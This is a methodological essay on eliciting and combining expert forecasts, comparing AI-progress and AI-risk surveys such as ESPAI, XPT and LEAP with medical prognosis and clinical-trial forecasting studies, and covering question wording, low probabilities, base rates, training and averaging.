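Clinicians in PiPS2 did well when they gave probabilities for fixed dates, but this doesn't show that asking about fixed years is better than asking for dates at fixed probabilities. PiPS2 compared the clinicians' probabilities only with a single best guess. Clinicians also answered the probability questions last, after they had thought about how long the patient would live. And they knew that every patient would die, most of them soon, while an AI milestone may be decades away or never come.

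The fixed-probabilities format has also worked in medicine. Stockler and colleagues studied Sydney cancer specialists who gave their survival estimates in this form. Half of the patients lived at least as long as the middle estimate, and 10% died before the time that 90% were expected to reach. The estimates were less accurate at the long end, where 17% of patients outlived a time that only 10% were expected to outlive. The medical evidence therefore supports asking for several points on a curve instead of one date, but it doesn't show which way of asking for them gives more accurate answers.

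Most errors in AI forecasts so far have come from expecting AI to progress too slowly. That is a reason to be careful about fixed years, which produce later dates. For capabilities that arrived early, the fixed-probabilities group may well have been closer. In 2023, about 250 people answered each of AI Impacts' 39 questions on particular tasks, with the formats assigned at random, and AI can now do some of those tasks. AI Impacts could now score the two groups separately, which would be the best available test. A fair comparison would have to include tasks that AI still can't do, because the tasks it has already mastered would favour whichever group gave the earlier dates.

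Until someone does this, fixed dates are the safer choice. If everyone gives a probability that the event will happen by the end of 2030, the organisers can score every answer on the same day, whereas the years people name for a 10% chance will differ, and some will be decades away. Fixed dates also let a sceptic give low probabilities throughout without having to name a year for something they don't expect. The organisers should still give a random part of the sample the other format and publish both results, because a gap as large as 17 years is worth knowing about.

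### All tasks and all occupations

A seemingly small change of wording produces an even larger gap in ESPAI. One version asks when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asks the same about every *occupation*. In 2023, respondents' forecasts put the chance at 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2022, the years were 2060 and 2164.

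An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the date for occupations is so much later, but they mention several possible reasons. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the version about tasks. The version about occupations follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may make full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, even though they were told in both versions to consider only what would be feasible.

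The assumption about disruption probably can't explain much of the gap. In the answers about tasks, the chance is 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it should be very roughly 30% by 2037. In the answers about occupations, it is only 10% by 2037. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to think there is about a two-in-three chance that science will break down badly within 14 years.

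Neither 2047 nor 2116 is obviously the right date, and quoting only 2047 leaves out half of the result. Respondents can read "every task" quickly without imagining a robot repairing a roof, but a list of hard jobs can make them forget how fast things might change.

ESPAI's questions about extinction show smaller effects. The 5% median from 2023 came from a question about the effects of "future AI advances". The median was 10% when the question asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcomes. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The averages, 16.2% and 19.4%, are closer together, but with 1,321 and 661 respondents, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

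Listing the alternatives may have the opposite effect. Almost all respondents also had to divide 100% among several possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. That category is at least as broad as the outcomes in the direct question, and respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist, so an average above 16.2% would have made more sense. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to a disaster when they also have to assign probabilities to the other outcomes.

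Doctors seem less sensitive to wording than people close to the patient are. In the intensive care study *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, the surrogates' predictions had an AUC of 0.69 when researchers asked for the chance of survival. When researchers asked for the chance of death, the AUC was 0.56, which is not reliably better than guessing. Doctors scored between 0.79 and 0.85 with either wording. The intervals around the surrogates' two scores overlap, so the difference may be luck. But it would make sense if people who know less about a subject were more affected by the wording of a question.

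### Probabilities below 1%

The largest effect of format appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's main report on XPT (Karger et al., 2023). The institute surveyed college graduates alongside the tournament. Those asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

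The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so nobody knows which mattered more. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one reader argued that people associate percentages with everyday uncertainty and "1 in X" with lotteries. Another expected the examples to have the larger effect. A survey could separate the two explanations by using four groups to test each format with and without the examples.

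The lower answer isn't necessarily the more thoughtful one. If the chance of extinction over 78 years really were 1 in 15 million, and stayed that low, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. People who had just read about lightning strikes may simply have looked for a number that sounded rarer. Most members of the public probably had no particular probability in mind before they were asked, so their answers depended partly on the format.

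AI Impacts doesn't think this undermines the 5% median among AI researchers. It argues in its *FAQ* that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave much higher figures, and it's hard to believe that someone who wrote 50% meant a tiny chance. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, even though they had presumably had more time to come across other small risks.

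The first argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to the college graduates. They too could have written 0% or 1%, yet their median was 5% in one format and almost zero in the other. The argument about people who have thought hard is better, since they are more likely to have had an opinion before the survey. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, also expected the effect to be smaller among XPT's experts and superforecasters. But even an effect a thousand times smaller could change a risk estimate by a factor of 750. Only an experiment on AI researchers can settle this, and it would be easy to include in the next large survey. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of asking about low probabilities among the five topics the institute most wanted to study.

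Rounding adds to the difficulty. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed trial investigators and found that 98% of forecasts for the primary outcome were multiples of five or similarly convenient numbers, such as 33% or 99%. The most common answer was exactly 50%, which some investigators may have used to mean "I don't know". Forecasts of timing are also rounded. The Sydney cancer specialists mostly predicted survival in multiples of three or four months.

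Rounding does little harm to forecasts of ordinary probabilities. Rounding to the nearest five points moves a forecast by at most 2.5 points and adds only about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score. But someone who believes a risk is 0.2% must choose between 0% and 1% if they answer in whole percentages, and between 0% and 5% if they answer in multiples of five. For an event that would kill eight billion people, 0.2% means 16 million expected deaths, 1% means 80 million and 5% means 400 million. Moving from 0.2% to 1% adds only 0.00006 to the expected Brier score, so a prize based on that score gives people almost no reason to be careful with such small probabilities.

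*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found answers of exactly zero in XPT for every category of extinction risk it examined, mostly from superforecasters. The analysis excluded these answers on the assumption that the forecasters had rounded down an extremely small chance. That is probably right, but a survey can avoid the guesswork by asking anyone who enters zero whether they mean less than 1 in 1,000, less than 1 in a million, or impossible.

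Rounding also makes medians unstable. When many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a small change in opinion can leave the median unchanged or double it. The medians for ESPAI's two extinction questions, 5% and 10%, therefore exaggerate the effect of the wording, since the averages differ by only a fifth.

### Vague questions and bundled scenarios

Some survey questions don't ask for a probability. ESPAI asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the answers whether people thought a development was likely, very harmful if it happened, or both. Doctors use a similar question, called the surprise question, when they ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within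 the next 6 to 12 months. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* says the question was meant to prompt doctors to think about palliative care, not to produce a forecast. Questions about concern can similarly show which subjects deserve a closer look, but nobody can score the answers for accuracy.

LEAP's three scenarios for AI in 2030 are far more detailed but still caused a dispute. In the "slow" scenario, the slowest that panelists could choose, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. One critic thought it strange to call this slow, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect such household robots until mid-2032.

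A LEAP researcher replied that the question asks which scenario *best matches* reality, so "slow" also covers a world with much less progress than that scenario describes. The researcher added that some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The question is therefore logically sound, but its result is hard to interpret. The panel's average forecast was that 28% of its members would choose "slow". A reader can't tell how much of that figure stands for a world with dishwashing robots and how much for one with no progress at all. The researcher agreed that the institute should mention the "best match" wording when it reports the results.

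A deeper problem is that each scenario combines many claims that need not come true together. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems. By 2030, AI could go well beyond that in mathematics while household robots still fell short of what the scenario describes. Panelists would then have to decide whether mathematics or household robotics matters more, and they might decide differently even if they agreed on the facts.

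LEAP used vote shares because they let the institute pay for accuracy on a question with no natural answer. The idea is related to reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which skilled forecasters predict one another's judgements. But vote shares can confuse panelists. Suppose a panelist sees a 51% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of so little change that nobody would. The expected vote share for "rapid" is 51%, but the most likely vote share is 100%, so two panelists with this same belief could reasonably give different answers.

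It would be better to split such a scenario into its parts and ask for the probability of each by the end of 2030. The institute reasonably worries about length, and dropped a section on AI's current abilities partly for that reason. But five short, scorable questions are more useful than one long description that respondents interpret in different ways. If a survey does need scenarios, the lowest one should describe a world in which AI is no better than it is today.

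### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, experts estimate how likely one event is if another happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025) to study how biological risk depends on the abilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The format suits this subject because few people know both fields well. A virologist may have a good idea of how much an AI tutor would help someone trying to make a dangerous virus, but no idea when such a tutor will exist. As an invented example, suppose virologists put the yearly chance of a serious attack at 0.5% without the tutor and 2% with it, and AI researchers see a 40% chance that the tutor will exist next year. The overall risk next year is

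0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.1%

If AI then progresses faster than the AI researchers expected, the virologists' figures are still useful. Someone only has to replace the 40%.

The same arithmetic can reveal inconsistent answers. In a survey connected with XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.225% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On the assumption that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1%. These two figures are consistent only if the chance of such AI arriving by 2070 is at most 22.5%, and lower if there is any risk without it. Medians don't have to fit together as one person's answers do, because different people can be in the middle each time. But the survey could have asked each superforecaster how likely such AI was to arrive by 2070 and shown them any contradiction.

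Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. In the invented example, the risk is four times as high with the tutor, but the tutor may not cause all of the difference. A world with the tutor next year would probably also have more investment in AI, more capable open models and perhaps weaker rules than a world without it. The same problem arises when doctors compare patients who had surgery with patients who didn't, since surgeons tend to operate on patients strong enough to survive it. A policymaker who wants to know what a safeguard would achieve needs a question in which only the safeguard changes.

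Conditional questions are slow to score. If each condition has a one-in-five chance of being met, about 80 out of 100 such questions will never be scored. So it makes sense to choose conditions that have a fair chance of being met within a few years, and always to ask for the unconditional probability as well.

### Rewriting a question about AI catastrophe

Suppose a survey team starts with this question: "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe in the coming years?"

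The first word to replace is "catastrophe", because one respondent will think of a stock market crash and another of human extinction. Survey designers could instead ask about "an event that kills at least 10,000 people within 12 months", which anyone can check against death counts.

"Cause" is harder to define. AI might design a virus, give a terrorist useful advice or write emails for an attacker who would have succeeded anyway. The team could count only deaths that probably would not have happened without AI, and appoint five people in advance to decide by majority vote. Some cases will still be borderline, but respondents will know who decides them.

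The question should replace "the coming years" with fixed dates, such as the end of 2028, 2031 and 2041. Three dates give a rough curve, and the first is close enough for the team to learn something soon. The survey software should flag any answer that gives a later date a lower probability than an earlier one. According to one participant, some people in the XPT made that mistake.

The question also leaves open what precautions governments and AI companies will take, so the team should ask for an overall forecast that accounts for the likely precautions.

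Next comes the answer box. It should accept decimals and show each answer in both forms, so that someone who types 0.2% also sees "1 in 500" before confirming it. The team should leave out examples of other risks, because nobody yet knows how much they influence experts. The question now reads:

> What is the chance that, by each of the dates below, an event will have killed at least 10,000 people within 12 months who would probably not have died without the use or actions of an AI system? Count only events that begin after today. The five people listed below will decide unclear cases by majority vote. Give your overall forecast, allowing for any precautions that you expect governments and companies to take. You can use decimals.
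>
> By December 31, 2028: ___ %
> By December 31, 2031: ___ %
> By December 31, 2041: ___ %

A conditional follow-up can then separate beliefs about AI's progress from beliefs about its dangers. The team could name one measurable ability, such as completing, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert a month, as measured by METR. They would ask how likely AI is to reach that level by the end of 2028, and what the respondent's forecast for 2031 would be if it does and if it doesn't. If someone answers 50%, 2% and 0.4%, their overall forecast for 2031 should be 1.2%. If they gave 5% earlier, the survey software can show them both figures and let them change whichever they believe less.

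Before sending out the survey, the team should watch about ten researchers answer the question while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts does with ESPAI. This will catch some misunderstandings but not every problem, since the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations has appeared in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team should therefore also give a random fifth of the sample a version that asks for "1 in X" instead of a percentage. If the two medians are close, the team can report one figure with more confidence. If they are ten times apart, it should publish both, because the difference would show how little readers can learn about the size of the risk from the experts' answers.

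## Preparing respondents: training, feedback and base rates

Even when a question is carefully worded, respondents may struggle with it because they rarely have to put a number on their beliefs. One remedy is to let them practise first. Doussau and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 46 specialists in breast cancer, 54 in leukemia and 48 in lymphoma. One group predicted the results of five recently finished trials and then learned how accurate they had been. The other group had no practice. Each specialist then forecast about eight trials that were still under way.

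The practice made no clear difference. The practised group had a Brier score of 0.21 and the other group 0.22, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if practice did nothing (p = 0.51). The small difference between their AUCs could also be due to chance (p = 0.24), and both groups were equally well calibrated.

The trial rules out a large benefit from a short session, but not a modest one. The published confidence intervals imply that practice could have worsened the Brier score by up to about 0.015 or improved it by up to about 0.035. An improvement of 0.02 would be well worth a short session, but the researchers would have needed about 470 specialists, rather than 148, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The forecasts covered only 25 trials, which matters less here than it did for judging the specialists' skill, because an unexpected result would have hurt both groups'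 scores.

The specialists also had little bias to correct. Their calibration index was 0.01, so if this is the calibration error in the Brier score, perfect calibration would have improved their score by only 0.01. Any larger gain would have required telling promising trials from unpromising ones more accurately, and a doctor can learn very little about that from five results from other trials. The principal investigators had far more to gain from better calibration. Their calibration error was about 0.06 for whether their trials would succeed and 0.41 for whether they would close on time. An investigator who learned that only 13.4% of trials closed on time would probably lower a forecast of 72%.

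Research on grant reviewers has found similar results. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, reviewers who received reports on their own scoring did not agree with one another more than reviewers who received a general report. But the same article describes an earlier study in which an 11-minute video, partly about how to assign scores, improved agreement. Better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, but a survey team may benefit more from explaining the answer scale than from telling people how they did on a handful of questions.

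### Training in geopolitical tournaments

The best evidence that training works comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years. Participants forecast 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

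The table gives Brier scores for people who worked alone. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of theirs. (This is only approximate, because a few questions had more than two possible answers.)

| When people made the forecast | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the question | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
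| Middle two weeks | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.195 | 0.18 |
| Last week | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Training improved the tournament forecasters' scores by 6% to 10%. The same improvement would have taken the cancer specialists from 0.22 to between 0.20 and 0.21. The practised group scored 0.21, so the two studies are compatible. With many more forecasters and questions, the tournament's organisers could detect an effect that the cancer trial would probably have missed.

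However, researchers disagree about what the training improved. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, so they could score well by picking easy questions or waiting until the answer was almost clear from the news. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, using a model meant to separate forecasting ability from these choices. The estimated benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

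Mellers and colleagues had dealt with part of this problem. They compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question, and training still helped after they allowed for how early and how often people made forecasts. But trained forecasters answered fewer questions in the first year, so training did affect their choices. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, a reply to the critics, Mellers argues that choosing questions and timing well is part of being a good forecaster, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

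That defence is reasonable for a tournament, but it doesn't apply to an AI survey, where the organisers choose the questions and everyone answers them within a few weeks. Training is useful to the organisers only if it improves respondents' judgement on the questions they are given.

Newer evidence from the same tournament is discouraging. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones in the second, third and fourth years, using a language model to analyse the reasons they gave for their forecasts. Trained newcomers wrote more and used more statistics, past cases and facts, as they had been taught to, but they were no more accurate. The difference in accuracy was 0.01 standard deviations, and a sample of this size makes a benefit above about 0.2 unlikely. The test result that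 Mellers and colleagues published for the second year implies a benefit of about 0.3.

The newcomers may have needed more time. Returning forecasters made up 86% of participants in the second year, and Karvetski and colleagues left them out of this comparison. Good forecasters may also tend to use these techniques without the techniques doing much to improve their forecasts. Across the tournament, people whose written reasons had these features tended to be more accurate, but teaching newcomers to write that way did not make them more accurate.

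### Enough outcomes to learn from

Mellers and colleagues mention three groups that earlier researchers had found to be well calibrated: meteorologists forecasting rain, expert bridge players judging whether they will make a contract, and people betting on horse races. People in each group make the same kind of judgement many times and soon learn whether they were right.

Forecasters need many outcomes to learn from feedback because each one reveals little about their accuracy. Suppose a doctor gives every trial a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 40%. Out of five trials, at least three will succeed about a third of the time, and the doctor will see nothing wrong. It takes about 47 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias. A meteorologist who forecasts daily gets 47 outcomes in less than seven weeks. A cancer specialist who forecasts eight trials a year would need about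 six years, plus the wait for the last results.

Forecasters can learn the wrong lesson from a few outcomes. In September 2011, the IARPA tournament asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts over the following weeks. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone (0.72 against 0.66 on the scale used here). A forecaster who learned only from that question might have decided to stop using base rates.

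Questions about AI capabilities partly meet these conditions. Benchmarks give clear scores, and LEAP's panelists answer five or six questions a month. But many of those questions take years to resolve, and a single advance can settle several, so a year on the panel may provide far fewer than 47 separate lessons. Forecasters can still learn. Todd reports finding two mistakes in forecasts from early 2025, correcting both by the end of that year and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

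AI catastrophe meets none of the conditions. Practice on benchmark questions might teach respondents to use probabilities consistently, but they can't learn from it whether their 5% estimate for extinction should have been 0.5%.

Feedback therefore makes most sense for a panel that answers questions year after year. The organisers can send each person their scores as questions resolve, which requires little effort from the panelist. For a one-off survey, 45 minutes of training is hard to justify. It would double the time LEAP's experts typically spent on a whole survey, and many busy researchers would probably drop out.

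### Starting from a base rate

An algorithm trained on base rates did better than the oncologists surveyed by Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, so another way to prepare people is to give them the base rate. Drug development has some of the best. Hay and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*, analysed the records of 835 companies from 2003 to 2011. Instrument Business Outlook gives their results for each stage:

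| Stage | Chance of reaching the next stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (small trials, mainly of safety) | 64.5% | 10.4% |
| Phase 2 (mid-sized trials) | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Phase 3 (large trials) | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| Application for US approval | 83.2% | 83.2% |

At three of the four stages, most drugs that reach the stage pass it, but only about one in ten drugs passes all four (0.645 × 0.324 × 0.601 × 0.832 = 0.104). Someone who judges each stage separately and doesn't multiply the probabilities can easily miss this.

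Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the chance that a new antidepressant will get past phase 2. The general rate is 32.4%, but a narrower one is available. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an analysis of 2006 to 2015 in which only 24% of psychiatric drugs passed phase 2, the lowest rate of 14 disease areas. The forecaster starts there and then adjusts for what is known about this particular drug. The adjustment is easiest in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

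new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is among successes ÷ how common it is among failures)

A 24% chance means odds of 24 to 76, or 0.32. If the drug had an encouraging early result of a kind twice as common among successes as among failures, the odds double to 0.63, or a 39% chance. A forecaster who was impressed by the early result and ignored the base rate might say 70%. That would be justified only if such results were more than seven times as common among successes as among failures. Evidence that strong is rare. The hundred disease and target pairs ranked highest by the statistical model in *Clinical Advancement Forecasting* were on average only 1.8 times as likely to advance as the rest. It would also be a mistake to lower the 39% because psychiatric drugs often fail, since the 24% already accounts for that.

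Even in medicine, base rates change. The chance that a drug entering phase 1 would eventually be approved was 10.4% in the data for 2003 to 2011 and 9.6% for 2006 to 2015. It was 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024).

By contrast, the success rate for cancer drugs rose for a time, from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015, according to *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018). The rate for 2000 to 2015 as a whole was 3.4%. *Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* gives a rate of 11.4% when it counts only the main disease for each drug. Someone could therefore defend a base rate for cancer drugs anywhere from 1.7% to 11.4%, depending on the year and the definition.

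### Trends in AI

For questions about quantities that change over time, such as a test score or a price, the equivalent of a base rate is the past trend. In XPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Such questions can make the rules look more reliable than they are, because a rule that always predicts no nuclear attack, for example, gets a perfect score every year until one happens.

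Fast trends are harder to extend with confidence, and small differences in the assumed growth rate soon produce large differences in the forecast. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares forecasts of spending on AI training. Superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending would grow by a factor of 2.3 at the superforecasters' highest rate, and by a factor of 10 to 180 across Epoch AI's range.

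METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete has a usable trend, but forecasters have to decide which part of the past to extend. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, the best published result at 80% reliability was about an hour and a half, although Todd notes that AI had already reached three hours in April. Two forecasters who both start from an hour and a half would make different forecasts if one thinks the length doubles every seven months and the other every four.

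| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 3.3 hours | 6 hours |
| End of 2030 | 384 hours (about 10 working weeks) | 24,576 hours (about 12 working years) |

The median LEAP expert's forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, close to the first column. Todd's forecast was 6 hours, the same as the second column, and Todd wrote in October that it seemed on track. The two trends differ by a factor of less than two at the end of 2026, but by a factor of 64 at the end of 2030, so a trend that predicts next year well can still predict the end of the decade poorly.

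Benchmark scores are also harder to extrapolate because they can't go above 100%. One mistake Todd corrected was treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent is a rise from 10% to 20%. Doubling also stops making sense near the top of the scale, so it's better to extend the trend in the odds. On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, 25% just after and about 41% a year later. If the odds had kept growing at the rate seen after the announcement, the score would have been about 55% in September 2026. Starting the trend just before the announcement gives about 90%. The actual score was 94%, but at the end of 2025 nobody could have known which starting point would work better.

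A past rate is only useful if its causes are still present. The 25-year record of mathematicians solving Millennium problems was a poor guide to what they could do with AI, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. It helps to ask what would have to stay the same for a trend to continue. For AI, the answer may include spending on computing, the supply of electricity and the methods companies use to train their models.

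### Comparison cases for extinction

Forecasters can't agree on a base rate for extinction because they can't agree on what to compare AI with. Someone might start with the roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, for which humans have existed. If an event has happened s times in n opportunities, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates its chance at the next opportunity as

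(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no extinctions in 3,000 centuries, this gives about 0.03% for the next century. Someone else might count new technologies that many people feared would end civilization. If there have been ten of these and none ended it, the same rule gives 8% for the next one. The second estimate is 250 times the first, although humanity survived in every case that either person counted.

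Both comparisons have serious weaknesses. For almost all of those 3,000 centuries, nobody could build a machine more capable than a person, so they may be poor evidence of what would happen if somebody did. The 8% comes mostly from having so few cases. The record of survival is also one-sided, because only a species that has survived so far can examine it. A third person might ignore both lists and look at what happened to other animals when humans arrived, which would suggest a much higher risk. That person would have to explain why AI, which people design and train, should resemble a competing species.

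Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which of these comparisons to use. Survey organisers who gave respondents one of them as "the base rate" would be taking a side.

### Showing respondents the figures

Any number in a survey can pull answers toward it, as the lightning statistics may have done in the institute's public survey on extinction. The chance of being struck by lightning has no bearing on human extinction, but respondents should move their forecasts toward past benchmark scores because those scores are evidence about future ones.

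Organisers risk measuring the effect of their own background material. Suppose respondents give equal weight to their own view and to a figure they are shown. If the organisers replace a figure of 10% with one of 20%, the average answer rises by five percentage points, even though the experts' own views about AI have not changed.

For capability questions, the organisers could sensibly show respondents all the past results with their dates and let them decide how to extend them. The organisers can calculate one or two trend forecasts themselves, keep them out of the questionnaire and publish them beside the experts' answers. Once the question resolves, readers can see whether the experts improved on the trend forecasts.

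A random half of the respondents could see the past results before they answer. The other half could answer first, then see the results and have a chance to revise. Their first answers would show what experts believe without help, and their revisions would show how much the results change their answers. Some people may stick to their first answer to look consistent, which is why the first half should see the results at the start.

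A big AI survey could test this more precisely than the cancer researchers could test the effect of practice. If 2,000 people each made about eight forecasts, and their scores varied as much as the specialists' did, the organisers could detect an improvement of about 0.01 in the Brier score. They would still need a few dozen separate questions to know whether the benefit would carry over to new questions.

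For extinction, the organisers should give no figure and ask people, after they have answered, which past cases they had in mind. The replies could show readers why the experts disagree, for example if most of the low estimates came from people who compared AI with earlier technologies and most of the high ones from people who compared it with a more capable species. The organisers shouldn't assume that the longest replies are the best, because Karvetski and colleagues found that human readers rated longer explanations more highly even though length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

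## Combining the answers

Survey organisers usually combine the answers into one figure, most simply by averaging them. Averaging helps because, when forecasts differ, their average has a smaller squared error than the individual forecasts have on average. Suppose one doctor gives a trial an 80% chance of success and another gives it 40%. If the trial fails, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while their average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.36. If the trial succeeds, the doctors' squared errors average 0.20, while that of the average forecast is 0.16. In both cases, averaging reduces the squared error by 0.04, which is the variance of the two forecasts (each is 20 points from their average, and 0.2² = 0.04).

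The same is true for any number of forecasters. Write f for one person's forecast, m for the average forecast and o for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Each person's error is (f − m) + (m − o), so the squared error is

(f − o)² = (f − m)² + (m − o)² + 2(f − m)(m − o)

Averaged over all the forecasters, the last term disappears, because the gaps between the forecasts and their own average add up to zero. That leaves

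average individual Brier score = Brier score of the averaged forecast + variance of the forecasts around it

The averaged forecast therefore can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage equals the size of their disagreement. It can still score worse than the best forecaster. If the trial fails, for example, the doctor who said 40% scores better than the average.

Averaging can improve the score even when the forecasters know nothing. People who pick numbers between 0% and 100% at random score 0.33, but the average of a large group of them is close to 50%, which scores 0.25. The gain depends on squaring the errors. If the trial fails, the two doctors are off by 80 and 40 points, or 60 on average, and their average forecast is also off by 60. Squared error is still the better measure, because scoring by plain distance would reward people for exaggerating.

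*Compromising improves forecasting* compares the average Brier score of team members in the IARPA tournament with the score of their averaged forecast. The averaged forecast could not have scored worse, so beating the members' average is little evidence that a pooled forecast is good. A harder test is whether the pooled forecast beats something outside the pool, such as always saying 50%.

### What pooling did for the oncologists

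The oncologists whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed had an average Brier score of 0.29, and pooling their forecasts for each trial improved it to 0.25. If the researchers pooled by taking a simple mean, that improvement of 0.04 equals the average variance among forecasts for the same trial, equivalent to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of all the forecasts was about 0.046, which leaves only about 0.006 for differences between the trials' average forecasts, a standard deviation of about eight points. Pooling had roughly the same effect as giving every trial a 34% chance.

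If many people each know a little about a question, averaging their answers should bring it out, because their separate mistakes cancel and the shared knowledge remains. If the oncologists' individual AUC of 0.52 had come from a faint but real signal hidden by independent, normally distributed errors, averaging about 46 forecasts per trial would have raised the AUC to about 0.63, but the pooled AUC was 0.43. If there were fifteen trials, six of them positive, the average forecast ranked the positive trial higher in about 23 of the 54 pairs of one positive and one negative trial, while guessing would get 27. So few trials can't rule out some hidden skill, but on this evidence averaging removed noise without adding insight.

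### The neurology trials

*Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* tested pooled forecasts directly. The researchers chose one major randomized trial each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), all due to close within six months, and recruited 71 experts in the three diseases. The experts had a harder task than the oncologists because they had to forecast the primary outcome separately for the patients on treatment and the patients on placebo.

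The researchers scored the averaged forecasts with an ordered Brier score, which suits results that fall into ranges with a natural order because it penalizes near misses less than distant ones. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that few patients will improve, 30% that some will and 20% that many will. That means a 50% chance of at least "some" and a 20% chance of "many". If many patients improve, the squared errors of these two forecasts are 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.445. If only some improve, the errors are 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.145.

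In stroke, the pooled experts did far worse than an algorithm that made noncommittal forecasts (0.340 against 0.185). In multiple sclerosis and ALS, they did about the same as the algorithm. The averaging identity also applies to this score, so the stroke experts' individual scores must have averaged 0.340 or worse.

Only 18% of the experts, or about 13 people, showed more skill than the noncommittal forecasts. The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 95% chance of containing the result, but only 44% of the experts gave a range that contained it. Experts who were working on a trial were about as accurate as those who weren't.

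The researchers concluded that their findings, if repeated on other trials, were a warning against simple ways of combining expert opinion. That condition matters because the study covered only three trials and the worst score came from one of them. *Comparison of Patient and Expert Perceptions of the Attainment of Research Milestones* reports on a survey about Parkinson's disease that may provide better medical evidence. The survey's main purpose was to test ways of combining forecasts, with those results due in later years.

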